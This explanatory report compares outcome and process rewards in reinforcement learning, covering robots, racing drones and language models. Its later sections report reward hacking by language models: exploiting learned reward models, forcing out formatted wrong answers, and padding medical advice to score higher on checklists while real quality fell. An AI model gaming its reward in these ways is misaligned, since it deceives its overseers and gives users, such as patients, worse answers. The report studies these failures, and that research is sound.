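In the lava grid, unshaped agents mostly failed because they couldn't find the gap. Shaping with the shortest-path potential guided agents through it. The straight-line potential, which ignores obstacles, had no clear benefit there and slowed learning in the wall grid with the smaller view.

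The researchers also tried a bonus that rewarded every move toward the goal without penalizing moves away from it, as in the circling bicycle example. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. The potential-based bonus was therefore much safer, even where it didn't speed up learning.

The low figure for the shortest-path potential in the wall grid comes mainly from three of the ten agents, which moved in loops and never learned. In those runs, episodes that ran out of time earned 2.5 to 2.8 points without discounting, while those that reached the goal earned only about 2.1. The exact form's reward for standing still seemed to be the cause, since PPO doesn't evaluate an action by the discounted return of a whole episode alone. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to all potentials except those of final states, which turned the reward for waiting into a small penalty. Two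 of ten agents still never learned, so the reward for waiting can't fully explain the failures.

The shortest-path potential used in the lava grid also requires a complete map, which the agents never saw. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from shaping and how much from this extra information.

### A running humanoid

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a much harder task. A simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, had to run at commanded speeds and turning rates. The policy controlled ten leg joints. The basic reward covered following these commands, moving smoothly, limiting effort and avoiding falls. Three further terms rewarded an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs.

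With direct shaping, the robot received these three terms in full at every time step, whereas with potential-based shaping it received only the change in each term. Jeon and colleagues found that the exact discounted form made training unstable, so they left γ out of the shaping rewards, as in the common progress reward. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, so the robot received the exact form plus one per cent of each term.

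Ten agents were trained with each reward function, then compared on the basic reward alone. All three groups reached similar performance. The agents with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher at the end. Their results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward.

Potential-based and direct shaping differed most clearly when the researchers multiplied the weight of one shaping term at a time by factors from 0.1 to 10. Potential-based shaping gave similar results over most of this range. With direct shaping, large weights led the robot to maximise the shaping term and run less well. Rewarding an upright body harmed running the most, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

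Some of this robustness may be due to how small the potential-based rewards were. The policy acted 100 times a second, and posture changes little in a hundredth of a second, so these terms were small even at ten times their normal weight. They still had an effect. Agents with only the basic reward ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected the gait.

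### Why robotics mostly uses other shaping

Most successful robots trained with reinforcement learning have used direct shaping, according to Jeon and colleagues. This is probably because designers often care how a robot moves as well as whether it completes the task. The extra programming that potential-based shaping requires is a weaker explanation, since any direct term can serve as a potential. With direct shaping, the humanoid ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly as specified, while potential-based shaping let it run at a height that suited the task, which averaged 0.639 metres. A designer who needs the lower posture, perhaps so that the robot fits through a doorway, has to make it part of the task reward.

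It can also be hard to find a potential that helps. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), on agents that navigate websites, argues for relaxing the guarantee partly because nobody knows the true potentials in complex environments. The guarantee holds for any potential, but a poor one may not speed up learning, as with the straight-line distance in the lava grid.

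Recent results on walking robots are mixed as well. *MAPL* (2026) presents a method that learns rewards for robot locomotion from preferences and adds potential differences to them. Removing the potential differences slowed learning and worsened final performance on all four tasks. But adding them to two competing methods often made training unstable or made it level off early. The paper suggests that the rewards in those methods were too poorly structured to serve as potentials.

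## Which kind of reward has produced better behaviour in robots?

In direct comparisons, robots rewarded for results have often behaved better than robots rewarded for moving in a prescribed way, though they usually took longer to learn. The most detailed evidence comes from drone racing, in which a drone has to fly through square gates in a fixed order as fast as it can. Researchers have tried rewarding drones for following a planned flight, for approaching the next gate and for beating an opponent.

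### A planned flight or progress through the gates

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compares two objectives for training a racing drone with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. For the first, trajectory tracking, a computer calculated the fastest possible lap in advance, and the drone lost reward whenever it deviated from the state planned for that moment. For the second, gate progress, the drone earned reward for the distance it gained towards the centre of the next gate. It also lost a little reward for rotating fast, lost 10 for a collision and gained 10 for finishing.

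Both drones flew well in the simplified simulation they had trained in, where the plan-following drone matched the planned lap time of 4.9 seconds. When Song and colleagues tested them in a simulation with more realistic aerodynamics, the plan-following drone failed, while the other still passed every gate with low lap times.

The plan used all the available motor power, so a drone that fell behind had little spare power to catch up. It still earned more reward for being near the position planned for that moment, and chasing that position could make it cut a corner or hit a gate. The gate-progress reward has no timetable, and the drone trained on it also flew closer to the middle of the gates, which left more room for error.

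Song and colleagues made a second comparison, which is easy to confuse with the first. They raced a drone trained on gate progress against two methods from optimal control, which calculate the drone's commands from a mathematical model during the flight. One tracked the planned trajectory. The other, contouring control, followed a planned path but chose its own timing. The table gives average lap times and success rates:

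| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning, gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulation | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Success rises from left to right as the objective prescribes less, but the last column also uses a different optimisation method. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) found that earlier comparisons between learned and classical drone controllers often favoured reinforcement learning, for example by giving only the learned controller full access to the task definition. The test with a single algorithm avoids this problem. Song and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning was simply the better optimiser, and found that optimal control was more accurate when both methods had to track the same trajectory.

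### Winning as the reward

Song and colleagues describe gate progress as a task-level objective. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, consider the same reward too prescriptive, because it encourages a drone to stay near the straight line to the next gate. They replaced it with rewards for racing results:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
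| Passing a gate ahead of the opponent | 10 |
| Passing a gate behind the opponent | 5 |
| Completing a lap in the lead | 50 |
| Crash that ends the flight | −2 |
| Each step in contact with something | −0.1 |

A further penalty discouraged fast rotation. Pasumarti and colleagues call this reward sparse, and they used it to train drones both alone and in pairs. They trained other drones, also alone and in pairs, with a reward for gate progress, and the paired version also rewarded overtaking.

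They used two tracks, a figure-eight and a more complex course with six gates, each with and without obstacles. The obstacles forced a drone to move away from the next gate before it could reach it. The drones had no sensor for obstacles but could learn where they were, because on these tracks each drone knew its own position. The table shows how the drones that had trained alone did in simulation, with 50 runs of three laps on each track:

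| Track | Progress reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100%, 4.76 s a lap | 100%, 5.29 s a lap |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | 98%, 5.72 s a lap |
| Complex | 98%, 5.68 s a lap | 94%, 6.42 s a lap |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

On the open tracks, drones trained with the progress reward were faster than those trained with the sparse reward, but they never completed a lap on the tracks with obstacles. Drones trained with the sparse reward solved one of the two obstacle tracks almost perfectly, but on the other they completed only a few individual laps, at about 10 seconds each.

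Speed was probably lower under the sparse reward because a drone flying alone is always in the lead. It earns the full reward for each gate however slowly it flies, so only discounting favours flying faster.

### What an opponent added

A drone that is slower than its opponent loses half the reward for a gate and the whole bonus for a lap. The two drones also improve together, so neither faces a much stronger opponent for long. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, which trained against copies of themselves, had the same advantage.

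Pasumarti and colleagues raced all four kinds of drone against each other in simulation, with 50 races for each pairing on each track. The drones trained in pairs with the sparse reward won 91.17 per cent of their races on average. Without obstacles, they beat the drones trained alone with the progress reward in all 50 races on the figure-eight and 42 of 50 on the complex track.

That average includes some easy wins, because in five of the twelve combinations of opponent and track, the opponent came from a group that could not get round the obstacles reliably or at all. Even if the sparse-reward drones won all of those races, they must have won about 85 per cent of the others. Their weakest results were on the open figure-eight, where they won 62 per cent of races against solo sparse-reward drones and 66 per cent against paired progress drones. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute many of the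 failures to opponents that flew into the sparse-reward drones or behaved in ways those drones hadn't met in training.

The drones also changed their behaviour according to the state of the race, although no reward specified how. On the complex track, a drone with an active opponent averaged 5.9 metres per second and peaked at 9.9. Once the opponent had crashed, it averaged 5.3 and peaked at 8.7, and it went through the final gate at 5.4 metres per second instead of 8.3. The slower flight makes sense under the reward function, since a drone without a rival will get the bonuses as long as it doesn't crash.

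In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced its opponent to the outside, where the opponent hit the frame. Nobody had written this blocking manoeuvre into the reward function. The penalty for crashing applies only to the drone that crashes, so the leader received no penalty for causing the collision. Pasumarti and colleagues also report overtaking.

### From simulation to real drones

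Pasumarti and colleagues flew the trained policies on real 32-gram drones without further training. The paired sparse-reward drone's average speed differed from its speed in simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the solo progress drone. The paired sparse-reward drone crashed less often than the solo progress drone and was the only one of the four kinds to complete the real figure-eight with obstacles.

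The races between real drones are much weaker evidence, because each pair of drones raced only three times. On the complex track, the paired sparse-reward drone won two races against the solo progress drone and drew the third after a collision. It also did better against the solo progress drone on the figure-eight, but the two had the same average win rate over all opponents because the sparse-reward drone drew all three races with the paired progress drone. The paired progress drone flew badly and lost to every other opponent. Its erratic flying made the sparse-reward drone crash in all three of their races, twice when the sparse-reward drone had a clear lead.

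### Was it the sparse reward or the competition?

The sparse reward is less sparse than its name suggests, because it rewards a drone for every gate it passes through. The drone therefore doesn't have to finish a race by chance before it can learn anything. The rules already require it to pass through the gates, so rewarding them doesn't encourage a detour. The same is true of the unavoidable checkpoints in Zhai and colleagues' mazes.

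Comparing the four kinds of drone roughly separates the effect of competition from that of a sparse reward. Adding an opponent while keeping the progress reward didn't help, as these drones often did worse than the solo ones and still failed at obstacles. Removing the progress reward without adding an opponent produced slower drones that failed on the hardest track. Only the drones with an opponent and no progress reward did well on all four tracks. These results support competition as an explanation at least as much as sparsity.

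A later experiment kept the progress reward and still produced racing tactics. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) rewarded drones for progress, gave them a small reward for their place in the race, and penalised them for flying too close to others. A drone on a typical lap gains about 0.3 per step from progress, while the difference between first and last place among four drones is worth 0.0075. Geles and colleagues report that the drones still learned to block, overtake, and yield when overtaking was unsafe.

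Those drones trained in a league, where their opponents included earlier versions of themselves and 20 fixed policies with different racing styles. In simulated races with one to eight copies of the same drone, they crashed 23 per cent of the time on average, compared with 78 per cent for drones that had trained alone. The solo drones couldn't observe their opponents, which accounts for part of the gap. Another group could observe opponents but had trained only with the same three partners. Those drones avoided each other almost perfectly, but completed only about 60 per cent of the course when each raced copies of itself. Pasumarti's drones had a similar weakness after training with a single partner.

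The league-trained drone completed all five of its real one-against-one races. Its opponent, a five-time Swiss champion, completed 53 per cent of the course on average. The drones received their positions from a motion-capture system while the pilot relied on a camera view, so the two sides did not have equal perception. Geles and colleagues did not try a sparse reward or add obstacles like Pasumarti's. Their results show that a drone trained with a progress reward can still race tactically on a course where flying towards the next gate usually works.

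Other designers reward the tactic itself. *Autonomous overtaking trajectory optimization using reinforcement learning and opponent pose estimation* (2026) describes a racing car whose reward function has seven parts. One part gives the car 1 for being ahead of its opponent and −1 for being behind, with values in between when the cars are close together.

### A race that a prescriptive reward won

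*MonoRace* (2026) used a much more prescriptive reward function. The system won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating the other AI teams and three human world champions in knockout races. It used a single camera and no motion capture, did all its computing on board, and reached a top speed of 28 metres per second.

The drone earned rewards for progress and for passing gates. It lost reward for crossing a gate off-centre, rotating fast, letting the next gate leave the camera's view, changing its motor commands abruptly, and crashing. One competition version also penalised low motor commands. The designers could cap the progress reward at a chosen speed for slower, safer flight.

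Some of these terms solved problems that a reward for winning in simulation would not have revealed. An early policy kept switching the motors between minimum and maximum power, which overheated them, so the team added the penalty for abrupt changes. The team needed the penalty for losing sight of the gate because it had trained the control network separately from the vision system. The control network received the drone's position directly during training, so only this penalty trained it to keep the camera pointed at a gate.

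The system came third in a separate event with four drones on the track, after it flew into another team's drone. It could not detect other drones, so a different reward function alone would not have prevented the crash.

### Why did the progress drones fail at obstacles?

The robot may have stayed in front of the obstacle because the progress reward made that a better strategy than avoiding it. Or avoiding it may still have been the best strategy, but the robot did not discover it during training. Simple arithmetic suggests that the second explanation is more likely.

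Suppose a drone is 4 metres from a gate and has to back off 0.8 metres to get round an obstacle. It loses 0.8 in reward while backing off and gains 4.8 on the way to the gate, for a total of 4, the same as without the obstacle. If the drone moves 0.08 metres per action, so that the whole trip takes 70 actions, and γ is 0.99, the discounted total is about 2.5, whereas hovering in place earns nothing. The drone can also earn more at later gates once it is past this one.

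A drone that learned perfectly would therefore make the detour, but one that learns by small changes loses reward when it backs off and gains nothing in return until it has found the whole way round. Waiting in front of the obstacle is then a local optimum, like the dead ends in Lehman and Stanley's mazes. On the complex track with obstacles, the drones rewarded for progress finished no laps but hit no gates or obstacles, which would be consistent with having learned to stop. On the figure-eight, however, they had 175 collisions in 50 runs, so they had not learned to wait there.

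This explanation is an inference that no experiment has tested. Pasumarti and colleagues say that the progress reward discourages moving away from the gate and constrains exploration, but they did not check which strategy was best under it. They could check by using the progress reward to score a drone that gets past the obstacles. If it scored higher than a drone trained on that reward, training must have missed a better strategy. The crash penalty might complicate the result, because a drone that usually hits the obstacle when it tries to pass may score higher by waiting, like the parked car in Knox and colleagues' example.

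### A penalty for time on arms and wheeled robots

Vasan and colleagues compared their minimum-time reward, a constant penalty for every step, with guiding rewards. In simulation, agents learned faster with the guiding reward. But by the end of training, agents with the minimum-time reward reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version of Reacher and twice as fast in the hard version. The researchers trained 30 policies with each reward function and tested each policy for 500 episodes.

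The minimum-time agents also stayed on target longer, although their reward function did not reward this. An episode ended only when the fingertip reached the target almost at rest, so they had to learn to stop. The agents with the guiding reward often failed to slow down enough. Part of the difference may therefore come from the condition for ending an episode. When scored by the guiding reward, the minimum-time agents did about as well in the easy task and better in the hard one.

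Vasan and colleagues then used the minimum-time reward on four real robots that learned from camera images. As in simulation, they counted how often the untrained robot hit its goal to predict whether learning would work. They set a threshold of 10 hits in 20,000 steps. Their algorithm learned from batches of 256 stored steps, so at this rate about one batch in eight would include a step that hit the goal. Collecting the 20,000 steps took between 13 and 33 minutes.

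| Robot and goal | Time limit | Average hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, approach a bean bag | 3, 6 or 30 s | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm, reach a target on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create, drive to a sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector, find its charger | 30 s | 11 | 160,000 |

All four robots learned their tasks, in five runs each. Vector needed about 4.4 hours of movement, and each of the others needed about an hour. For the Franka arm, the count showed in advance that a 30-second time limit was a poor choice. But the robot experiments mainly confirm that learning works above the threshold. The evidence that learning goes badly when hits are rare comes from the simulations.

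The two reward functions were compared on only two of the real robots, the UR5 and Franka arms. There the guiding reward depended on how much of the target appeared near the middle of the camera image. The minimum-time policies were only marginally faster and stayed on target longer. Their advantage was much smaller than in simulation.

### Walking to a place or at a speed

Designers usually train legged robots to walk at a speed chosen by an operator or a planning program. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) instead gave a four-legged robot a target position and six seconds to get there. The reward was proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance to the target, but the robot received it only in the last second. Before that, it could choose its own path, speed and gait.

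They compared this reward with two others, one for keeping to a commanded speed and one that used the same distance formula throughout the episode. The table shows the hardest terrain that each policy crossed in at least 95 per cent of simulated trials:

| Terrain | Speed | Distance throughout | Distance in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, step height | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
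| Random steps, height | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles, length | 0.35 m | none | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The speed reward interfered with jumping gaps. A robot has to accelerate to jump a gap and slow down after landing, but it loses reward whenever its speed differs from the commanded speed, so the reward can change which behaviour is best. Robots with a speed reward learned to trot, because trotting keeps the body's speed nearly constant. Robots that only had to arrive on time found an asymmetric three-phase gait, which needed less motor torque at low speeds. At high speeds, the difference largely disappeared.

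The continuous distance reward's failure at obstacles looks more like the drones' problem. Suppose an obstacle stops the robot 2 metres from its target. Standing there for six seconds earns 0.2 per second, or 1.2 in total. If the robot instead spends three seconds on a detour about 3 metres from the target and the next three at the target, it earns 0.1 per second and then 1 per second, or 3.3 in total. The detour earns more overall, but the robot has to accept a lower reward at first. When only the last second counts, the robot loses none of this reward by moving away, which makes the detour easier to discover.

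Rudin and colleagues still had to guide the learning. At the start of training, they rewarded the robot for moving toward the target, and removed this reward once the task reward reached half its maximum. They also penalised standing still far from the target. Without this penalty, the robot waited until the last moment and then sprinted, because walking incurred penalties for effort and rough movement, and discounting made later penalties count for less.

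Training was also less stable with this method, and a different random seed could make a run fail. In every run, the robot learned to walk in only one direction relative to its body and had to turn round to go back. On a real robot, the policies jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed a 0.55-metre box, although climbing required a motion-capture system.

Later work found further limits to rewarding arrival. *Prepare to Turn* (2026) points out that a robot trained to stop at a single target may slow down at each one when it has to pass several in a row. According to *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025), position rewards also generally need a lot of extra shaping to produce smooth movement. That project taught its robot a smooth gait from recorded animal movements, and used a position reward so that the robot was free to find its own way round obstacles.

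### How few rewards are enough for walking?

Reward functions for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used fewer than ten and added a term only if the robot needed it. Simulated Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids learned to follow speed commands on rough ground while being pushed. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the policies also worked on real robots.

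Seo and colleagues' reward function still described much of the gait. Besides following the commanded speed and staying upright, the robot had to lift its feet to a suitable height, keep them parallel, avoid extreme joint positions and move smoothly. The penalties started small and grew as the robot learned to stay up longer, which made early exploration easier. The team also used training data that encouraged symmetrical walking. They did not compare their reward function with a longer one under the same conditions, so the result shows that a short reward function can be enough, but not that it produces better walking.

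The number of terms in a reward is also a poor measure of how much freedom it gives the robot. Rudin's speed reward was a single objective, yet it favoured trotting. Several of the penalties used with the arrival reward, such as those for motor torque and collisions, let the robot choose its gait. *LoComposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes the limits a robot must operate within from preferences about its gait. It trained a four-legged robot without a prescribed gait and used an energy term to favour efficient movement. The robot adapted its walking to the terrain and worked outside the simulation without further training.

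*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) replaces hand-tuned reward terms with constraints, and uses this method to teach Tachyon 3, a robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs, to stand up. The paper suggests that many successful walking robots may have required a lot of unreported trial and error with reward values. If so, a published reward function could have few terms and still have taken a lot of work to find.

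Long lists of reward terms are still used. *FT-WBC* (2026) trains a legged robot with an arm to keep working after a fault. Its walking rewards cover speed, body stability, smoothness, energy, foot clearance, foot placement, contact forces, collisions and slipping, but they don't enforce a fixed pattern of steps.

Sometimes the movement itself is the task. Seo and colleagues also trained a G1 to imitate recordings of people dancing, lifting a box and pushing, by rewarding it for matching the recorded motion. The real robot completed a dance of more than two minutes. A reward only for reaching the final pose would not have specified the movements leading up to it.

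## Does the same trade-off appear in language models?

Designers who train language models to reason by trial and error face much the same trade-off between rewarding only the final answer and rewarding the steps. But a language model has already trained on a huge amount of text, so it often finds a right answer early, whereas an untrained robot might never reach its goal.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

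A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe how this fits the terms of reinforcement learning:

| Term | Robot and charger | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | the robot's cell | the question and the text so far |
| Action | a move | the next token |
| Episode | one trip | one complete response |
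| Reward | 1 at the charger | usually 0 until the end, then a score for the response |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | usually 1 |

With γ at 1, a long solution earns as much as a short one, so the model loses nothing by checking its work.

In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. In programming, it can run the code against tests. A common training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to the same question and compares their rewards:

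Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes the tokens of a response more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn 1, A is 1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question, which is the bootstrap problem again. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a question gets at least one correct response in about 15 per cent of its groups of 16, and that 1 per cent chance comes from its earlier training on text.

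An outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, is an open reward function. A process reward is regulative because it scores each step of the reasoning. These step scores usually come from a process reward model, a second model trained to score steps using either human labels or how often continuations of a step end in a correct answer.

Process rewards can be less restrictive than the waypoints beside the table, because a judge can accept any valid step on any route. But the judge has to recognise unfamiliar steps as valid. A strict judge also penalises a wrong step that the model later corrects, even though catching mistakes is a useful habit.

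### What the first comparisons found

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps, using school-level word problems. Both produced about the same number of correct answers, and feedback on final answers needed less labelling. But they needed feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it, to reduce faulty reasoning behind correct answers.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used harder problems to compare two verifiers, which are models that judge solutions. One learned from automatic checks of the final answer, and the other from people's checks of every step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of ways to improve models after their main training, reports that the verifier trained on steps improved performance by about 8 per cent over the other. Lightman and colleagues concluded that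 process supervision was clearly better.

These verifiers picked the best of several solutions that another model had written. That model didn't train on their scores, so it couldn't learn to exploit their errors. The experiment showed that step labels produce a better verifier, but a verifier that picks solutions well can still be a poor source of reward for a model that trains on its scores.

### Do outcome rewards need more data?

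Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a model needs only modestly more examples to learn from a score for the whole solution than from a score for each step, even though the single score contains less information.

Their method recovers step rewards from totals. Suppose a task has two steps, with a choice of A or B and then of C or D. Three recorded runs have these totals:

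- A then C: 1.0
- A then D: 0.6
- B then C: 0.7

D is worth 0.4 less than C, and B is worth 0.3 less than A. So B followed by D must be worth 0.3, although nobody has tried it. With more steps and noisier data, the learner finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, then trains on them as if someone had supplied them.

The theorem limits how far the fitted rewards can misjudge the return of a policy:

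error ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C log(K/δ) / N)

H is the number of steps, N the number of recorded runs, K the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, for any action in any state, of how often the policy takes that action there to how often the recorded runs did.

The benefit is that C compares how often individual actions are taken, not how often complete routes are followed. Suppose the recorded runs chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always chooses the same action at each step. The new policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the recorded runs did, so C is 2, provided the state doesn't record earlier choices. But it follows its complete route about a million times as often (2²⁰). In the theorem, learning from totals depends on C, whereas researchers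 had expected it to depend on the ratio for complete routes. Doubling the number of steps can still require eight times as many runs because of the H^(3/2) factor.

The result assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, that each step reward depends only on the state and the action, and that the true reward function is among those the learner considers. The recorded runs must also cover whatever the new policy does.

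Coverage is much worse in language models because their state contains all the text so far. D after A and D after B are then actions in different states, so the three runs no longer reveal the value of B then D. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the level of tokens, covering states and actions amounts to covering complete responses. In the 20-step example, C rises from 2 to about a million. The guarantee for process rewards depends on the same C, so outcome rewards are still not much worse, but neither guarantee is much help in estimating how many solutions a real model needs. The theorem also applies only to data already collected, so it doesn't address the problem of finding a first success.

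### Rewarding progress instead of promise

Jia and colleagues also analyse a common way to make process rewards without human labels. A reference policy completes the solution many times from a given step, and the average final score, called the policy's *Q-value*, shows how promising the step is. The designer can reward either the Q-value or the *advantage*, which is the Q-value minus the policy's expected score before the step.

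The choice matters, for example, when a model can solve a problem either by a familiar method that always scores 0.8 or by an unusual one that scores 1 if the second step is right and 0 otherwise. The reference policy picks each method half the time and gets the unusual method's second step right one time in ten, so its expected score is 0.45 at the start.

| | Familiar method | Unusual method, done correctly |
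|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.8 | 1 |
| Q-values of the two steps | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1 |
| Sum of Q-values | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Advantages of the two steps | 0.35, 0 | −0.35, 0.9 |
| Sum of advantages | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Rewarding Q-values makes the familiar method best, because it rewards a promising position again at every step, like rewarding the robot arm for holding its brick. The sums of the advantages differ by 0.2, as do the final scores. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any reference policy as rewards keeps the best policy the same. These advantages are in effect the task reward with potential-based shaping, using the reference policy's expected score as the potential.

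The first step of the unusual method still earns −0.35, so a model that hasn't yet learned the second step will move away from that method, even though it scores highest under the reward function.

### DeepSeek-R1

In the best-known experiment with outcome rewards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero directly from a base model, which had only learned to predict text (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). R1-Zero received one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

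The researchers left out human examples of reasoning because they suspected that these would limit what the model explored. People's written solutions often omit the checking and second thoughts that led to them. The researchers also avoided neural reward models, whether for steps or for outcomes, because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would have taken more computing power. Their objection was to learned reward models in general, and a later stage of the project supports it. When they rewarded helpfulness with a learned model that scored only the final summary, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

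R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At each step it generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions, which comes to about 5.3 million responses in total. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent.

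The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as a sudden change in how the model reasons. However, they doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and accuracy and length both jumped at that point, so some of the change may come from the longer limit.

### The price of readable reasoning

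R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning with an additional reward equal to the share of words in the intended language.

Guo and colleagues tested the language reward separately on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward, but kept to one language with it. The model trained with the reward did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. The reward is purely regulative, because it rewards a way of reasoning that has no bearing on whether the answer is right. DeepSeek accepted the small loss in performance to make the reasoning easier to read.

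The examples of readable reasoning seem to have cost more at first:

| Test | R1-Zero | After the examples | After the first reinforcement learning stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
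| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The final model is better than R1-Zero at programming and following instructions, about equal on AIME, and worse on the Chinese mathematics olympiad and the science questions. This pattern fits the idea that human examples narrow what a model explores, but doesn't prove it, because the stages also differed in their data and length of training. Guo and colleagues blame the early drop on the small number of examples.

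### How models exploit step rewards

Even a small reward for format can keep a model from becoming more accurate. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer difficult medical questions by searching the web. When they added a format score to the correctness score, the format score climbed steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. The model had learned to force out an answer before it ran out of room, because a properly formatted wrong answer still earned some reward.

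The format score was only a small part of the total, but GRPO can magnify a small bonus. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong, and four of them earn 0.1 for their format. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the formatted responses get an advantage A of 1 and the others get −1. A bonus of 1 would have produced the same advantages. So on questions the model can't yet answer, it learns only about format, and it learns this as strongly as it would from a larger bonus.

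R1-Zero also received its format reward for wrong answers, and it still learned mathematics. The format was probably so easy that nearly every response soon earned the reward, which then stopped affecting how responses in the same group compared. In a long web search, finishing in time remains difficult, and the agent has to trade it off against searching further.

Checklist rewards fail in a similar way. For questions without a single correct answer, developers often have a judge model score a response by adding up points for each criterion it meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained to give medical advice with this total as its reward. The model's score on the kind of checklist used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors, which measured whether the response got the main decision right, fell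 from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers saw the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the reward changed. Their method, *ProRubric*, gives points for a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

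| Edit | Change in summed reward | Change under ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name an extra item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning shifted either reward by about one point. Under the sum, deleting the most important advice therefore lowered the reward by no more than rewording could, and naming one extra item raised it by more than the deletion lowered it.

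Cutting the answers by 42 per cent did not change the doctors' score, so length alone did not explain the harm. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The complete ProRubric method raised the doctors' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The harm also depended on the subject. Two judge models that saw no checklist preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine, but both preferred the trained model's in creative writing and dialogue.

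### Adding up steps or taking the worst one

Summing the scores for reasoning steps can be exploited in the same way, because extra steps can raise the total. A correct solution with four steps that each score 0.9 would total 3.6. A solution with one wrong step that scores 0.1 and nine harmless restatements that each score 0.9 would total 8.2.

| Way of combining | Correct, 4 steps | One error, 10 steps |
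|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Summing the step scores rewards a model for adding unnecessary steps. Averaging them removes most of that incentive, but nine trivial steps can then nearly hide a fatal one. Taking the minimum suits mathematics better, since a single wrong step can ruin a proof. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Jie Cheng and colleagues found that training on summed step scores collapsed almost at once, while training on the minimum did about as well as training on checked answers, in fewer training steps.

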